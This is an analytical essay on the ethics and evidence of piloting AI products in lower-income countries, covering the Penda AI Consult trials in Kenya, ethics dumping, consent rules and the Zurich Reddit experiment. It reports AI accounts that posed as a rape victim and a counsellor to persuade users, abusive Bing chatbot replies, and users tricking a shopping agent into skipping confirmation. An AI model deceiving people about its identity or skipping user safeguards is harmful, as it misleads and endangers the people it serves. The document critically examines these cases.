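*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics in Kenya between January and April 2025. Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of its clinical officers. Clinical officers have three years of training and an internship, and do most of the work of family doctors in Kenya. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which officers had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. In the main study period, which began in March, officers with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

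The tool had a much smaller effect at first. In February, treatment errors were only 4.3 per cent lower with it, and officers often ignored its warnings. Between 35 and 40 per cent of their visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the comparison group, where the tool ran without showing its alerts. Penda then appointed respected colleagues as coaches, tracked how often each officer left an alert unresolved, and told officers how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell to 20 per cent, while the comparison group's share stayed at about 40 per cent.

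Korom and colleagues treat the improvement as evidence that active support matters. They are probably right, but the study can't isolate the effect of coaching, because during the first month Penda also made the software faster and revised the alerts, and officers were getting used to the tool. The reductions in treatment errors in the two periods were 4.3 and 12.7 per cent. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that a difference this large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time.

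*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the later randomised trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and measured what happened to them. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. It failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit.

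Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon in Nairobi, had warned in March 2026 against celebrating the earlier result before the evidence was complete (Okumu, *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*). The two results are compatible, though. Reviewers in the randomised trial also preferred the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers who had the tool. But about 98 per cent of patients avoided treatment failure anyway, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. It could easily have missed a smaller benefit, or any benefit that takes more than two weeks to appear.

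Support also differed, as the trial added no incentives to use the tool. Officers fully followed only 19.5 per cent of the 1,000 red alerts that experts reviewed. The trial began four days after the first study ended, so some officers in its comparison group had probably just spent eleven weeks using AI Consult. In the first study, the share of visits in which the tool's first signal was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent among its users, which suggests that they had learned to avoid common mistakes. If those in the comparison group kept these habits, the trial understated the tool's benefit relative to officers who had never used it.

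### What Nairobi could tell another country

Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinics with fewer resources might gain more, because Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them regular feedback. But such clinics may also lack the electronic records, fast internet connections and coaches that the tool relied on. It isn't clear whether a health ministry elsewhere should adjust the result up or down.

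The tool's benefit also depends on how often clinicians already make errors. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error in every 13.9 visits, which implies that raters found such errors in about 57 per cent of the comparison group's visits. If clinicians in another country made errors in 20 per cent of visits and the tool again prevented 13 per cent of them, it would prevent one in about 39 visits. This estimate assumes that the percentage reduction would be the same there, which nobody has shown.

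For the patient to benefit, catching an error also has to lead to treatment. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her recognise a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started the child on medication. In a district with no specialist within reach, the same alert might have changed the infant's notes but not the treatment.

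### From careful pilot to ordinary operation

A pilot's surroundings include the people running it, who are often more attentive than those who take over later. Researchers used a Kenyan school programme to measure how much this can matter. Schools hired extra teachers on short contracts, which made classes smaller and gave the teachers a reason to perform well. In earlier randomised trials in western Kenya and India, hiring contract teachers had raised test scores. *Scaling-up Proven Education Interventions* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2012) describes a new trial across all eight Kenyan provinces, in which an international charity ran the programme in some schools and the Ministry of Education ran it in others. J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning* gives the sample as 192 government primary schools.

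Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues report in *Scaling Up What Works* that the charity's version raised test scores across diverse settings, but the government's had no effect. Because the charity succeeded in varied places, local conditions are unlikely to explain the government's failure. Bold and colleagues attribute it to limits on the government's ability to carry out the programme and to political forces that expansion set off. Better management might have eased those limits. The political reaction is harder to test in advance, because a small trial threatens few people's interests. The result is not unique to Kenya. *Live tutoring calls did not improve learning during the COVID-19 pandemic* cites several studies in which a programme had larger effects under a charity than under a government.

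When a ministry takes over an AI pilot, the people working with the model may be less careful, even if the model stays the same. In the Thai trial of 7,651 patients, retinal specialists re-read every image as a precaution. Thailand's target was to screen 60 per cent of people with diabetes each year, or about 2.7 million. If the country's 200 retinal specialists re-read all those images, each would have to check 13,500 patients a year, more than 50 every working day. A national programme would have to drop or reduce this safeguard, and the pilot's safety record would then no longer show how safe the programme was.

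### What a larger pilot would catch

Some effects of scale appear as soon as enough people use a product at once. When Penda gave AI Consult to half its officers, the tool became much slower because so many requests arrived together, and advice sometimes came too late to be useful. Testing before the rollout had not revealed the problem. Engineers rewrote the software, and the average response time fell to under three seconds.

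Other effects depend more on the number of users in one place than on the total. A restaurant that might receive fifty calls a day from AI agents at full scale will get very few during a pilot that spreads 100,000 users across a country. The company would learn more about such restaurants from a pilot that reached most people in one town, even with a tenth as many users.

A company can sometimes calculate an effect of scale that its pilot was too small to produce. In the Thai trial, 31.5 per cent of patients were referred for further care, some of them only because of poor images or weak eyesight. If that share held for 2.7 million people, that would mean about 850,000 referrals a year, or 17 per working day for each retinal specialist. Other eye doctors could see some of these patients, and repeat screening would probably find fewer new cases, so the figure is too high as a forecast. Even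 so, a queue could form that nobody would have noticed at nine clinics.

Larger pilots also show more of what users learn from one another. Agweyu and colleagues note that officers who share a clinic may exchange clinical reasoning, so the tool can influence people who never use it. Similarly, a consumer may discover how to make a shopping agent skip its confirmation step and post the trick online, and others may post a warning. For either to spread, a pilot has to last long enough and include enough people who talk to one another.

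### What no ordinary pilot can show

Attackers make more effort when they can earn more money. Suppose a fraudster could earn five cents per user by tricking a shopping agent, and the trick would cost $10,000 to develop. Attacking a pilot with 50,000 users would earn only $2,500, so the fraudster would have no reason to try. Attacking a release to 50 million users would earn $2.5 million. A pilot would need 200,000 users for the fraudster to break even, and a patient fraudster might still keep the trick secret until the full launch. A company can hire people to attack the product before then, but it has to guess how much effort real attackers will eventually make.

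Reliance develops slowly and depends on what people expect. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long use of such tools could erode clinicians' skills. During the Nairobi studies, about half the officers worked without AI Consult, so the clinics still had many who were used to working without it. If every officer had it for years, managers might hire less experienced staff or spend less on training. An outage or a bad update would then do more harm than it could have in 2025, and it could affect every clinic at once.

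A pilot could show this only if it lasted for years and the clinics believed the tool would stay. By then, the company could no longer withdraw it easily.

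## Ethics dumping and the choice of test populations

A company that launches a product country by country chooses who will use it first, before anyone fully knows its risks, and it may prefer people who are in a poor position to object. Drug trials raised the same problem long before AI products did. The most serious accusation against a sponsor that chooses its test population badly is ethics dumping.

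### What ethics dumping means

The term "ethics dumping" comes from the European Commission's *Reducing the risk of exporting non ethical practices to third countries*, a 2014 call for research proposals. It referred to exporting research practices that Europeans would reject at home on ethical grounds. The call covered both private and public research. Schroeder and Cook, in *Looking for Justice from the Health Industry*, compare ethics dumping to environmental dumping, in which a country's waste goes to wherever the law is less strict.

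The Commission then funded a project called TRUST, which collected real cases. Schroeder, Chatfield and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics Dumping*, list three conditions that all of these cases met:

1. A partner from a high-income country took part in a project in a low- or middle-income country.
2. The partner's own country would have prohibited or severely restricted the activity, or people there would have considered it unethical.
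3. The research harmed or exploited someone or something, such as participants, local researchers, communities, animals or the environment.

Some researchers export a practice deliberately. According to a 2013 press report, a British neuroscientist ran experiments on wild-caught primates in Nairobi and acknowledged that Britain would not have allowed them. Others are careless. In 2010 geneticists published genomes from San people in Namibia without seeking the community's approval, and San leaders considered some of the conclusions private and insulting. Schroeder and colleagues don't accept ignorance of local customs or laws as an excuse, since an unintended harm is just as bad for the person who suffers it. Intent still affects the remedy, because better advice may be enough for a careless company, but someone has to enforce the rule if a company moved a test to avoid it.

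Exploitation, which means taking unfair advantage of someone, is broader than ethics dumping. A company can exploit testers in its own city, but dumping requires a border and a double standard. Ordinary offshoring crosses a border without necessarily lowering the standard. The Hastings Center's *Research in Resource-Poor Countries* gives some common reasons for offshoring, including how widespread a disease is, access to more participants, and fewer financial and regulatory constraints. Only the last raises a suspicion of dumping, and even then the rule that the sponsor avoids may be pointless. Research that answers a local need also differs from dumping. Scientists test a malaria vaccine in Malawi because people catch malaria there, and a trial in Norway would be allowed but useless.

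### The TRUST Code and the Declaration of Helsinki

The TRUST code of conduct (2018) sets out 23 articles under four values: fairness, respect, care and honesty. The European Commission adopted the code for its research funding in August 2018. Fairness requires researchers to decide with local partners whether the research is locally relevant. Respect means they should seek approval from a local ethics committee even if one at home has already given it. Honesty rules out withholding information because participants are poorly educated or speak another language.

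The TRUST code's articles on care are the most useful for judging a pilot. Researchers must agree beforehand with local partners on a complaints procedure that participants can really use, and must offer it to them. They should not carry out research in a poorer country that a rich one would prohibit or severely restrict. The code allows exceptions for specific local conditions, such as a disease that rich countries don't have, but researchers then have to justify the exception publicly, a rule the code calls "comply or explain".

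In *Why values*, Andanda draws on her experience as an ethics reviewer for the European Research Council. She writes that applicants often promise to report their findings to the communities they study but set aside no money to translate them. A company makes much the same mistake when it invites complaints from Telugu speakers through a form in English.

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) is the main international statement of ethics for medical research. It asks researchers to consider how benefits, risks and burdens are distributed, and requires ethics committees in both the sponsoring and the host country to approve international studies. It permits research on particularly vulnerable groups only if the research responds to their needs and they stand to benefit. The research must also be impossible to do with a less vulnerable group, unless excluding the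 vulnerable group would prolong or worsen its disadvantages. Participants who still need a treatment that worked should be able to get it after the trial.

Neither document binds a company that pilots a shopping agent. The Declaration covers medical research, so it would apply to the Nairobi trial of AI Consult but not to Gemini Tasks. The two documents are still the best models available, because their drafters had to deal with cases where reasonable people disagreed about what was fair.

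### The HIV trials of the 1990s

In 1994 researchers showed that giving the drug AZT to HIV-positive women during pregnancy and labour, and to their babies for six weeks after birth, cut transmission of the virus to the babies by about two-thirds. The treatment soon became standard in rich countries. It cost about $800, which most poor countries could not afford, so researchers looked for a shorter and cheaper course. Bayer (2016) reports that 16 trials were under way in developing countries, nine of them with American government funding. In all but one, the control group received a placebo.

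Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, physicians at the advocacy group Public Citizen, objected in 1997 that the sponsors were withholding a drug they knew to work. By then, no researcher in the United States could have given pregnant women a placebo. Lurie and Wolfe wanted the trials to compare the short course with the long one. *The Ethics of Clinical Research in Third World Countries*, Angell's editorial in the New England Journal of Medicine, compared the trials to the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left poor Black men with untreated syphilis for decades. Two members of the journal's editorial board resigned over the comparison.

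Varmus and Satcher, who headed the two American agencies involved, agreed that testing drugs on poor people solely for use in rich countries would be wrong. But these trials were looking for a treatment that the host countries could afford. Women there had no treatment and were not going to get the long course, so the useful question was whether the short course was better than nothing.

A placebo also made the trials smaller and faster. Suppose that HIV infects one baby in four without treatment, one in eight with the short course and one in 12 with the long one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, a trial needs about 150 mothers in each group if it compares the short course with a placebo, and about 840 in each group if it compares the short course with the long one. In February 1998 a placebo-controlled trial in Thailand showed that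 a short course cut transmission by about half, and sponsors began to stop using placebos.

Another Thai trial later compared courses of different lengths without a placebo group. Public Citizen's *New England Journal of Medicine Study Proves Mother-Infant HIV Prevention Trials* reports infection rates of 6.5 per cent when both mother and baby had the long course, 4.7 per cent when only the mother did and 8.6 per cent when only the baby did. These differences could easily have been due to chance. Public Citizen, a party to the dispute, argued that using this design in the earlier trials would have saved hundreds of infants. At a minimum, the trial showed that researchers could learn something useful without a placebo.

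The HIV trials met the first two conditions for ethics dumping, but whether they met the third depends on what the placebo group is compared with. A woman in that group was no worse off than if the trial had never taken place, but much worse off than if the sponsors had given her a drug they could afford. The 2024 Declaration supports the second comparison. It allows a placebo in place of a proven treatment only if participants face no added risk of serious or irreversible harm, and a baby's HIV infection is surely such a harm. The TRUST Code is less clear, because its exception for local conditions leaves open whether poverty counts as one.

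The host country's agreement doesn't establish that a trial is ethical either. Public Citizen's *Crucial Data Ignored in Justifying Placebo Studies* quotes a US government memo of January 1995, according to which some Ivorian physicians were uncomfortable with the placebo. Lurie suggested that scientists who did agree may have had to choose between a placebo trial and no trial. Companies may now use the same defence for a medical chatbot, arguing that its users would otherwise see no doctor. This is a reasonable argument for offering the chatbot, but a poor one for leaving out a safeguard the company could easily provide.

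### Pfizer in Kano

In 1996, during a meningitis epidemic in northern Nigeria, Pfizer tested an antibiotic called Trovan on about 200 children at a hospital in Kano. Half received Trovan and half received ceftriaxone, an established drug. Five children died in the Trovan group and six in the ceftriaxone group. Some survivors had lasting injuries such as deafness, which meningitis can also cause.

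Families said nobody had told them their children were in an experiment. They also alleged that Pfizer gave too little ceftriaxone, which would have made Trovan look better by comparison. The hospital apparently had no ethics committee at the time, and someone seems to have written the approval letter later and backdated it. Pfizer denied wrongdoing and said parents had agreed orally. In 2009 it settled with Kano State for $75 million.

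Unlike the HIV trials, the Kano trial gave every child an active drug. It also took place where the disease was, since a trial in Ohio would have found very few cases. That was a good scientific reason to choose Kano, but it did not reduce Pfizer's obligations to the families. The first condition is clearly met. The second is met if the reports about consent and approval are right, because an American hospital could not have run the trial without both. Nobody has shown that Trovan killed more children than ceftriaxone did. With about 100 children in each group, the true death rate on Trovan could have been anywhere from about seven percentage points lower to five higher than on ceftriaxone. The stronger argument for the third condition is that Pfizer exploited the families, who had gravely ill children and little time to ask questions.

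### Digital ethics dumping

Floridi (2019), in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, extends the term to digital technology and adds a second step to the definition, so that digital ethics dumping involves exporting research that would be unacceptable at home and then importing the results. For example, a company could train a face-recognition system on personal data in a country with weak privacy law, in a way that would be illegal in the European Union, and then sell the system in Europe without penalty. Floridi compares this to banning genetically modified crops but allowing people to import them.

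For an AI pilot, the import could be a model the company improved using conversations from the pilot market. Floridi thinks the import is harder to police because the finished product doesn't show where the company tested it. Private companies can also move their research more easily than universities that depend on public money.

On this view, the host country doesn't have to be poor. Floridi suggests that tests of self-driving cars in some American states could count as ethics dumping, because the United States never signed the 1968 convention that requires a driver to control the vehicle at all times. That stretches the term a good deal, because American companies testing in their own country are not exporting anything, and American voters can change the law if they dislike it.

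### Facebook's test in six countries

On 19 October 2017 Facebook changed its news feed in Bolivia, Cambodia, Guatemala, Serbia, Slovakia and Sri Lanka. According to Global Voices, posts from news outlets, charities and political parties disappeared from the main feed unless the organizations paid to promote them. Users could still find them by clicking a button for a separate feed called Explore.

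SiliconANGLE's *Facebook tests news feed changes that could hurt small publishers* (2017) quotes the Slovak journalist Filip Struhárik, who found that the reach of several pages fell by two-thirds in the first two days. Some publishers reported only a quarter of their usual interactions. Silicon Republic's *Facebook clarifies News Feed experiment for online publishers* (2017) cites a Guardian figure of a 60 to 80 per cent drop in engagement. These figures come from the publishers' side and measure slightly different things, but they all indicate a severe loss. CIMA, an American organisation that supports independent media, described activists in Serbia losing touch with their audiences. Quartz reported that other journalists accused Facebook of experimenting with fragile democracies.

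Facebook said within days that it had no plans to extend the test, and ended it on 1 March 2018. Adam Mosseri, who ran the news feed, explained that people surveyed were less satisfied with what they saw, according to Fortune (2018). In *Ending the Explore Feed Test* (2018), the company accepted criticism that it had made important information harder to reach and had not explained the test clearly. It also promised to change how it chose places for tests.

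Most of these countries meet the first condition for dumping, but Slovakia, a high-income member of the European Union, does not. The second condition is doubtful, because no American law would have prevented the same test in Ohio. American publishers and politicians would have put Facebook under heavy pressure over it, but nobody outside the company knows whether that influenced its choice of countries. The third condition is met if the publishers' figures are roughly right, although the test harmed publishers and campaigners more than the users whose feeds Facebook had changed.

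There could have been a good scientific reason to test on whole countries. A small random sample can't show how the change affects the press, because a newspaper barely notices if only one per cent of users lose its posts. But Facebook said it ended the test because of a result about users' satisfaction, which it could have measured with a random sample in any country. Judging by what it said it learned, most of the harm to publishers was unnecessary. Publishers in all other countries benefited, because the change never reached them.

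### The Bing test in India

Microsoft's 2022 test of GPT-4 on Bing users in India also fits the definition only in part. It meets the first condition, because a company from a rich country ran it in a poorer one. Madhyamam reports that users didn't know what they were testing. If Microsoft skipped the joint safety board, as the journalists' sources say, it broke a rule it shared with OpenAI, but that rule presumably applied to tests in the United States as well as in India. The second condition requires that Microsoft would not have run such a test on Americans, and nobody has published evidence either way. As for the third, users apparently received abusive replies, but no serious injury is known. Calling the test ethics dumping would go beyond the evidence, although the secrecy makes the accusation hard to rule out.

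### The charge against an AI pilot

A critic who accuses a company of treating a country as its test population usually relies on four claims. The first is that people in the pilot market face a higher risk than those who get the product later. This is true of almost any successful pilot, because the company fixes the faults it finds. The higher risk doesn't show that anyone acted unfairly, since people who buy the first version of a phone take the same kind of risk. It is more troubling when the company could have chosen a place where the same faults do less harm. In the earlier example of the appointment agent, errors led to five times as many missed appointments where clinics sent no reminders, so a company that starts in such a country does more harm to its first users for each fault it finds.

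The critic also claims that these users have weaker protection. They may have no regulator with the power to stop the pilot, and no affordable way to sue. In a panel included in Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), Maia Levy Daniel of the Trust and Safety Foundation described most Latin American proposals for AI laws as too generic to guide companies. The company can make up for some of this itself by offering users in Peru the same compensation, warnings and support staff that it offers in Canada, whatever Peruvian law requires.

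The claim that the benefit goes elsewhere is strongest when a company perfects a product in one country and later withdraws it or raises the price beyond what people there can pay. It is weak when users keep the product and get the improved versions, as Indian users of Gemini Tasks apparently do.

The last claim is that nobody in the pilot market had a say. Grace Chege, a researcher at the ILINA Program, told the same panel that the leading companies usually decide alone which parts of a model to release and sometimes who may use them. Craig Ramlal of the University of the West Indies said the Caribbean similarly depends on foreign systems and has little control over local data.

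A pilot for which all four claims are true comes close to ethics dumping. If only the first is true, the country merely got the product early. Weak protection and the lack of a say are the hardest to excuse, because a company can correct both without giving up the pilot. The charge is also much weaker when the company tests at home at the same time. Google included the United States in the early stages of auto browse, Gemini Tasks and Call for Me, so few of the recent launches look like attempts to protect people at home by testing a dangerous product abroad.

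### Arguments for including a country

Leaving a country out of pilots also has drawbacks. Its people wait longer for a useful product, and the company does not learn how the product works for them. The Declaration of Helsinki requires medical researchers to weigh the harms of excluding a vulnerable group against those of including it.

Leaving a country out of a pilot may not spare its people the risk. People in the 184 markets that Gemini Tasks reached after its first six were still the first in their countries to use it, but without the close attention that a pilot should bring. For speakers of Hausa or Telugu, a careful pilot may be safer than first getting the product in a general release.

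People may also want early access. Madhyamam reports that ChatGPT has around 180 million monthly users in India, so many Indians would probably welcome a new assistant. Chege pointed out that African developers have used openly available models to build their own health and education tools. But people who want a product may not agree to test an unfinished one, so ChatGPT's popularity is weak evidence that Indian Bing users would have agreed to try GPT-4 before its safety review.

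Outsiders who refuse a pilot on a country's behalf can be patronising. Schroeder and colleagues quote a principle from medical ethics under which a developing country "determines for itself" whether research is acceptable. They also show that outsiders can be just as patronising when they decide in favour of a project. An American university developed a genetically modified banana to treat vitamin A deficiency in Uganda, although some Ugandan bananas already contained more of the nutrient than the new one would have.

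It is often unclear who can speak for a country. A ministry that wants investment may welcome a pilot that patients' groups oppose. One company planned to test an Ebola vaccine on 200 adults and 200 children in an African country with no cases of the disease, but suspended the trial after members of the public objected. Asking several local groups takes longer than asking one ministry, but makes it more likely that someone will point out a problem before the pilot starts.

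### Does weak oversight produce weak evidence?

There is a hopeful argument that fairness and good evidence go together. If a company picks a market because few people there will complain to a regulator, harms will go unrecorded, and a clean record will prove little. A company that wanted reliable results would therefore avoid such markets out of self-interest.

Suppose a product seriously harms one user in 10,000, and a company pilots it with 100,000 people. About ten of them will suffer serious harm, whichever country the company chooses. In a country where half of such harms are reported to the company, the chance that it hears of none is under 1 per cent. In a country where only one in 50 is reported, the chance is 82 per cent. Someone who initially put the chance of this fault at 50 per cent should lower it to less than 1 per cent after hearing of no harms in the first country, but only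 to 45 per cent in the second.

Official records can also leave out the people at greatest risk. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes a system in a Latin American country that scored 3.9 million children for their risk of harm. The system actually predicted whether the authorities would separate a child from the family, because it could predict that outcome best. Many abused children never enter the separation programme. The system rated citizens as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children, many of whom lacked the identity number needed to appear in the records. Checking the system against the same records would not have revealed the children it missed.

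But the hopeful argument fails when the company measures outcomes itself. The trial of AI Consult followed patients in Nairobi for 14 days, so it could detect bad outcomes without relying on a regulator. A company can also find faults in a model's replies by reading its own logs, wherever the user lives. It could therefore choose a country with weak courts, monitor users there closely and get excellent evidence while putting them at risk. The placebo trials of AZT, for example, were very informative even though their ethics were contested.

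People can still complain where regulation is weak. Journalists in Slovakia measured the damage from Facebook's test within days, and users in India publicly described the Bing chatbot's behaviour. The hopeful argument therefore applies mainly to clean records that rest on an absence of complaints, and it can't replace a rule about where companies may test.

### Fewer than twenty published audits

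An outside audit can find harms that users never notice. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, of the auditing group Eticas, looked for published audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. They counted those commissioned by an operator or funder as well as those by independent outsiders. They found fewer than 20 in a decade, or roughly 10 to 15 by the strictest definition, and no full audits in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. By comparison, researchers have identified 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

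The published audits show the kind of evidence that is missing elsewhere. Eticas examined Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient's condition may be getting worse. In 2,874 records from one hospital, 67.9 per cent of the men aged 18 to 39 whom the system flagged died, compared with 39.3 per cent of the flagged women in that age group. The system also missed more of the women who later died. Patients could not have complained about either disparity because they had no way to discover it.

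Many audits never reach the public. Eticas completed its audit of the child-welfare system in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released the report. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but couldn't get access to it.

The count has limits. Eticas sells such audits, Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithmic auditors, and a search for published reports will miss private ones. Their comparison with Britain, where the government counted 524 firms that sell AI assurance services, compares firms with published reports. Most of the systems are government tools rather than consumer products. The number is still small, so a company that points to the lack of bad news from a pilot in Kenya or Indonesia is relying on places where outsiders have hardly looked.

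Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame a lack of funding more than a lack of skill. Eticas carried out 13 lighter assessments in sub-Saharan Africa, Asia and the Pacific with money from a German development agency. In every system it assessed, it found risks that developers could act on. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want development banks and charities to make independent evaluation a condition of their grants. This condition would not apply to most commercial pilots, because companies fund those themselves.

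### Choosing the first country fairly

The Declaration's rule on vulnerable groups suggests that a company choosing a test population should first ask whether it could learn the same thing from people who are better protected. A company can test an English-language shopping agent in its home country first, because finding the agent's basic faults doesn't require a poorer country. A medical assistant in Hausa eventually has to be tested with Hausa speakers, and keeping it out of Nigeria would only preserve their disadvantage.

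London notes that people have disagreed about what it means in practice for research to respond to a community's health needs. A company could easily claim that its pilot does this, because almost any country would benefit from a better assistant. A stricter test would require the pilot to answer a question about that country's own users, such as whether the medical advice is correct in Hausa, and would require that those users keep access to the product if it works.

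Fairness also depends on a company's record over several launches. Some country has to bear the risk of going first, but if the same country does so with every risky product and others always receive the repaired version, the company owes that country's people a reason. "Comply or explain" would require the company to publish that reason before the launch, when local groups could still object.

In medicine, people who object to a trial could take their objection to an ethics committee in the host country. Most commercial pilots have no such committee, so the company has to find people who are free to say no and don't depend on it for money or access.

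## Consent when a whole market is the test group

Even when local groups approve a pilot, the users may not have agreed to take part, and some may not know that it is a pilot. Medical researchers usually need informed consent from each participant. A company that launches a product in a whole country rarely asks users to do more than accept its terms of service.

### What informed consent requires

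To give informed consent, participants must be told what will happen and what could go wrong, understand it, and agree without pressure. They must also be free to withdraw later without penalty.

Accepting terms of service seldom meets this standard. In *The biggest lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) asked 543 students to join an invented social network. Three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98 per cent missed clauses planted in the terms, including one that gave up their first-born child as payment. Even a careful reader would rarely learn from such documents which test is running or what its risks are. Someone who needs the account for work can't easily refuse, and a user who dislikes a new version can usually leave the service but not return to the old version.

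Joining a beta programme comes closer to consent, but a user who agrees to test "unfinished software" might accept the risk that an app crashes and not the risk that it sends money to the wrong person.

### Facebook's emotional-contagion experiment

In January 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week to find out whether emotions spread between users. For one group, each post containing positive words had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being left out. A second group had negative posts left out in the same way, and control groups had posts left out at random. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word in every 1,000 and four more negative words in every 10,000.

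These effects are tiny, and word counts measure feelings only roughly. But a small average effect can hide strong reactions in a few people, and the paper describes no attempt to exclude users with depression or to tell anyone afterwards.

Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy. By any ordinary standard, the users had not consented, since they didn't know about the experiment and couldn't refuse it. Forbes later reported that the policy did not mention research until four months after the experiment. The journal that published the paper added an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out, but accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules on human research.

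Those rules, known as the Common Rule, cover research that US federal agencies conduct or fund. A review board has to approve the research, and participants must normally consent. The board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the research would be impractical without the waiver, and the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare. Companies that fund their own research are mostly exempt. Drug and device makers have to follow similar rules from the Food and Drug Administration, and Maryland extends the federal rules to all research on people in the state, whoever pays for it. Hancock worked at Cornell University, but Cornell's review board decided it didn't need to approve the experiment because Facebook had run it and Hancock had seen only the results.

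The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Companies can argue that a pilot falls outside this definition by describing it as product improvement. A company that uses its pilot in India as evidence about Brazil is generalising in the everyday sense, but lawyers would probably still call the result internal business information. The distinction rarely matters for pilots without federal funding, because the rule mainly covers federally funded research.

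### The EU rules on real-world testing

In European law, the rules for testing an AI system depend on its type and whether it is already on the market. Article 60 of the EU AI Act applies to tests of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, before their release. A company must get the national regulator to approve a test plan, although 30 days without a response counts as approval where national law allows this. The test can last six months and be extended once by up to six more. The company must be able to reverse the system's decisions, and it is liable for any damage.

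Article 61 of the EU AI Act requires participants to consent before a test begins. The company must first tell them the purpose of the test, any inconvenience it may cause, how long they will take part and how to have a decision reversed. Participants receive a dated copy of their consent, can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and can have their personal data deleted. The main exception is for law enforcement authorities, who may run a test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. The test must then have no negative effect on the people involved, and the testers must delete their data afterwards.

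The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) widened these rules. Companies can now use the same procedure for AI in products such as medical devices and toys. A new Article 60a lets member states permit tests of AI in cars, aircraft and machinery. Those tests still require consent, but the AI's decisions do not have to be reversible, presumably because some actions, such as braking a car, cannot be undone.

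Articles 60 and 61 and the wider testing rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. The amendments postponed most other obligations for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, but they did not postpone the consent rules.

This creates an odd incentive for now. A company that formally tests a hiring tool before its release needs a regulator's approval and each participant's consent. A company that simply starts selling the same tool in December 2026 needs neither under the AI Act. The postponed obligations will apply to that tool later only if the company significantly changes its design. (Data protection and discrimination law apply in both cases.)

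Few consumer pilots would need consent under Article 61, which covers tests of high-risk systems before they go on the market. An agent that books flights is not high-risk, and releasing a product to subscribers in one EU country already puts it on the market. The article is more useful as a model for companies that choose to ask users for consent.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used undisclosed AI accounts to argue with people on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, where users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. According to *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers ran a field experiment because earlier studies had mostly relied on paid participants who knew they were being observed, so it was unclear whether AI would be as persuasive in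 ordinary life.

The researchers randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of AI reply. Generic replies used only the post itself. Personalised replies also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's earlier posts. The third kind came from a model trained on past comments that had won deltas. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because people had deleted the others.

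| Kind of reply | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| Generic AI | 16.8% |
| Personalised AI | 18.0% |
| AI trained on winning comments | 9.0% |
| Human comments | 2.7% |

The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks because the researchers didn't assign posts at random to human or AI replies. In addition, a model chose the best of 16 drafts for each AI comment, whereas the human figure includes every direct reply, however careless. The comparison among the three AI versions is sounder, and it shows no clear benefit from profiling users, the most intrusive part of the experiment. If the posts were split about evenly, the true effect of personalisation could be anywhere from a drop of about seven percentage points to a rise of about ten, so the researchers learned very little from the profiling.

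The design was partly defensible because people on this forum ask for arguments against their own views, and a researcher checked every comment before posting it. The university's ethics committee had approved the study. The researchers told the forum's moderators that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

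Users had asked for arguments from people, under rules that banned AI-generated comments. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released and found that 42.9 per cent claimed some personal identity or experience. A reader can check an argument about teachers' pay without knowing who wrote it, but the value of personal experience as evidence depends on whether the writer actually had it.

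The moderators complained after the researchers disclosed the experiment in March 2025. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but described the risks as minimal and declined to block publication. Reddit made legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. A spokeswoman told SWI swissinfo.ch that the faculty's ethics committee now intends to contact online communities before such experiments.

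The committee's new approach would give moderators a chance to refuse, which matters because part of the harm was to the forum itself. Sarah Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell, asked whether its members would still trust that they were talking to people. Anyone who joined after the experiment could have the same doubt, even though no researcher had ever replied to them.

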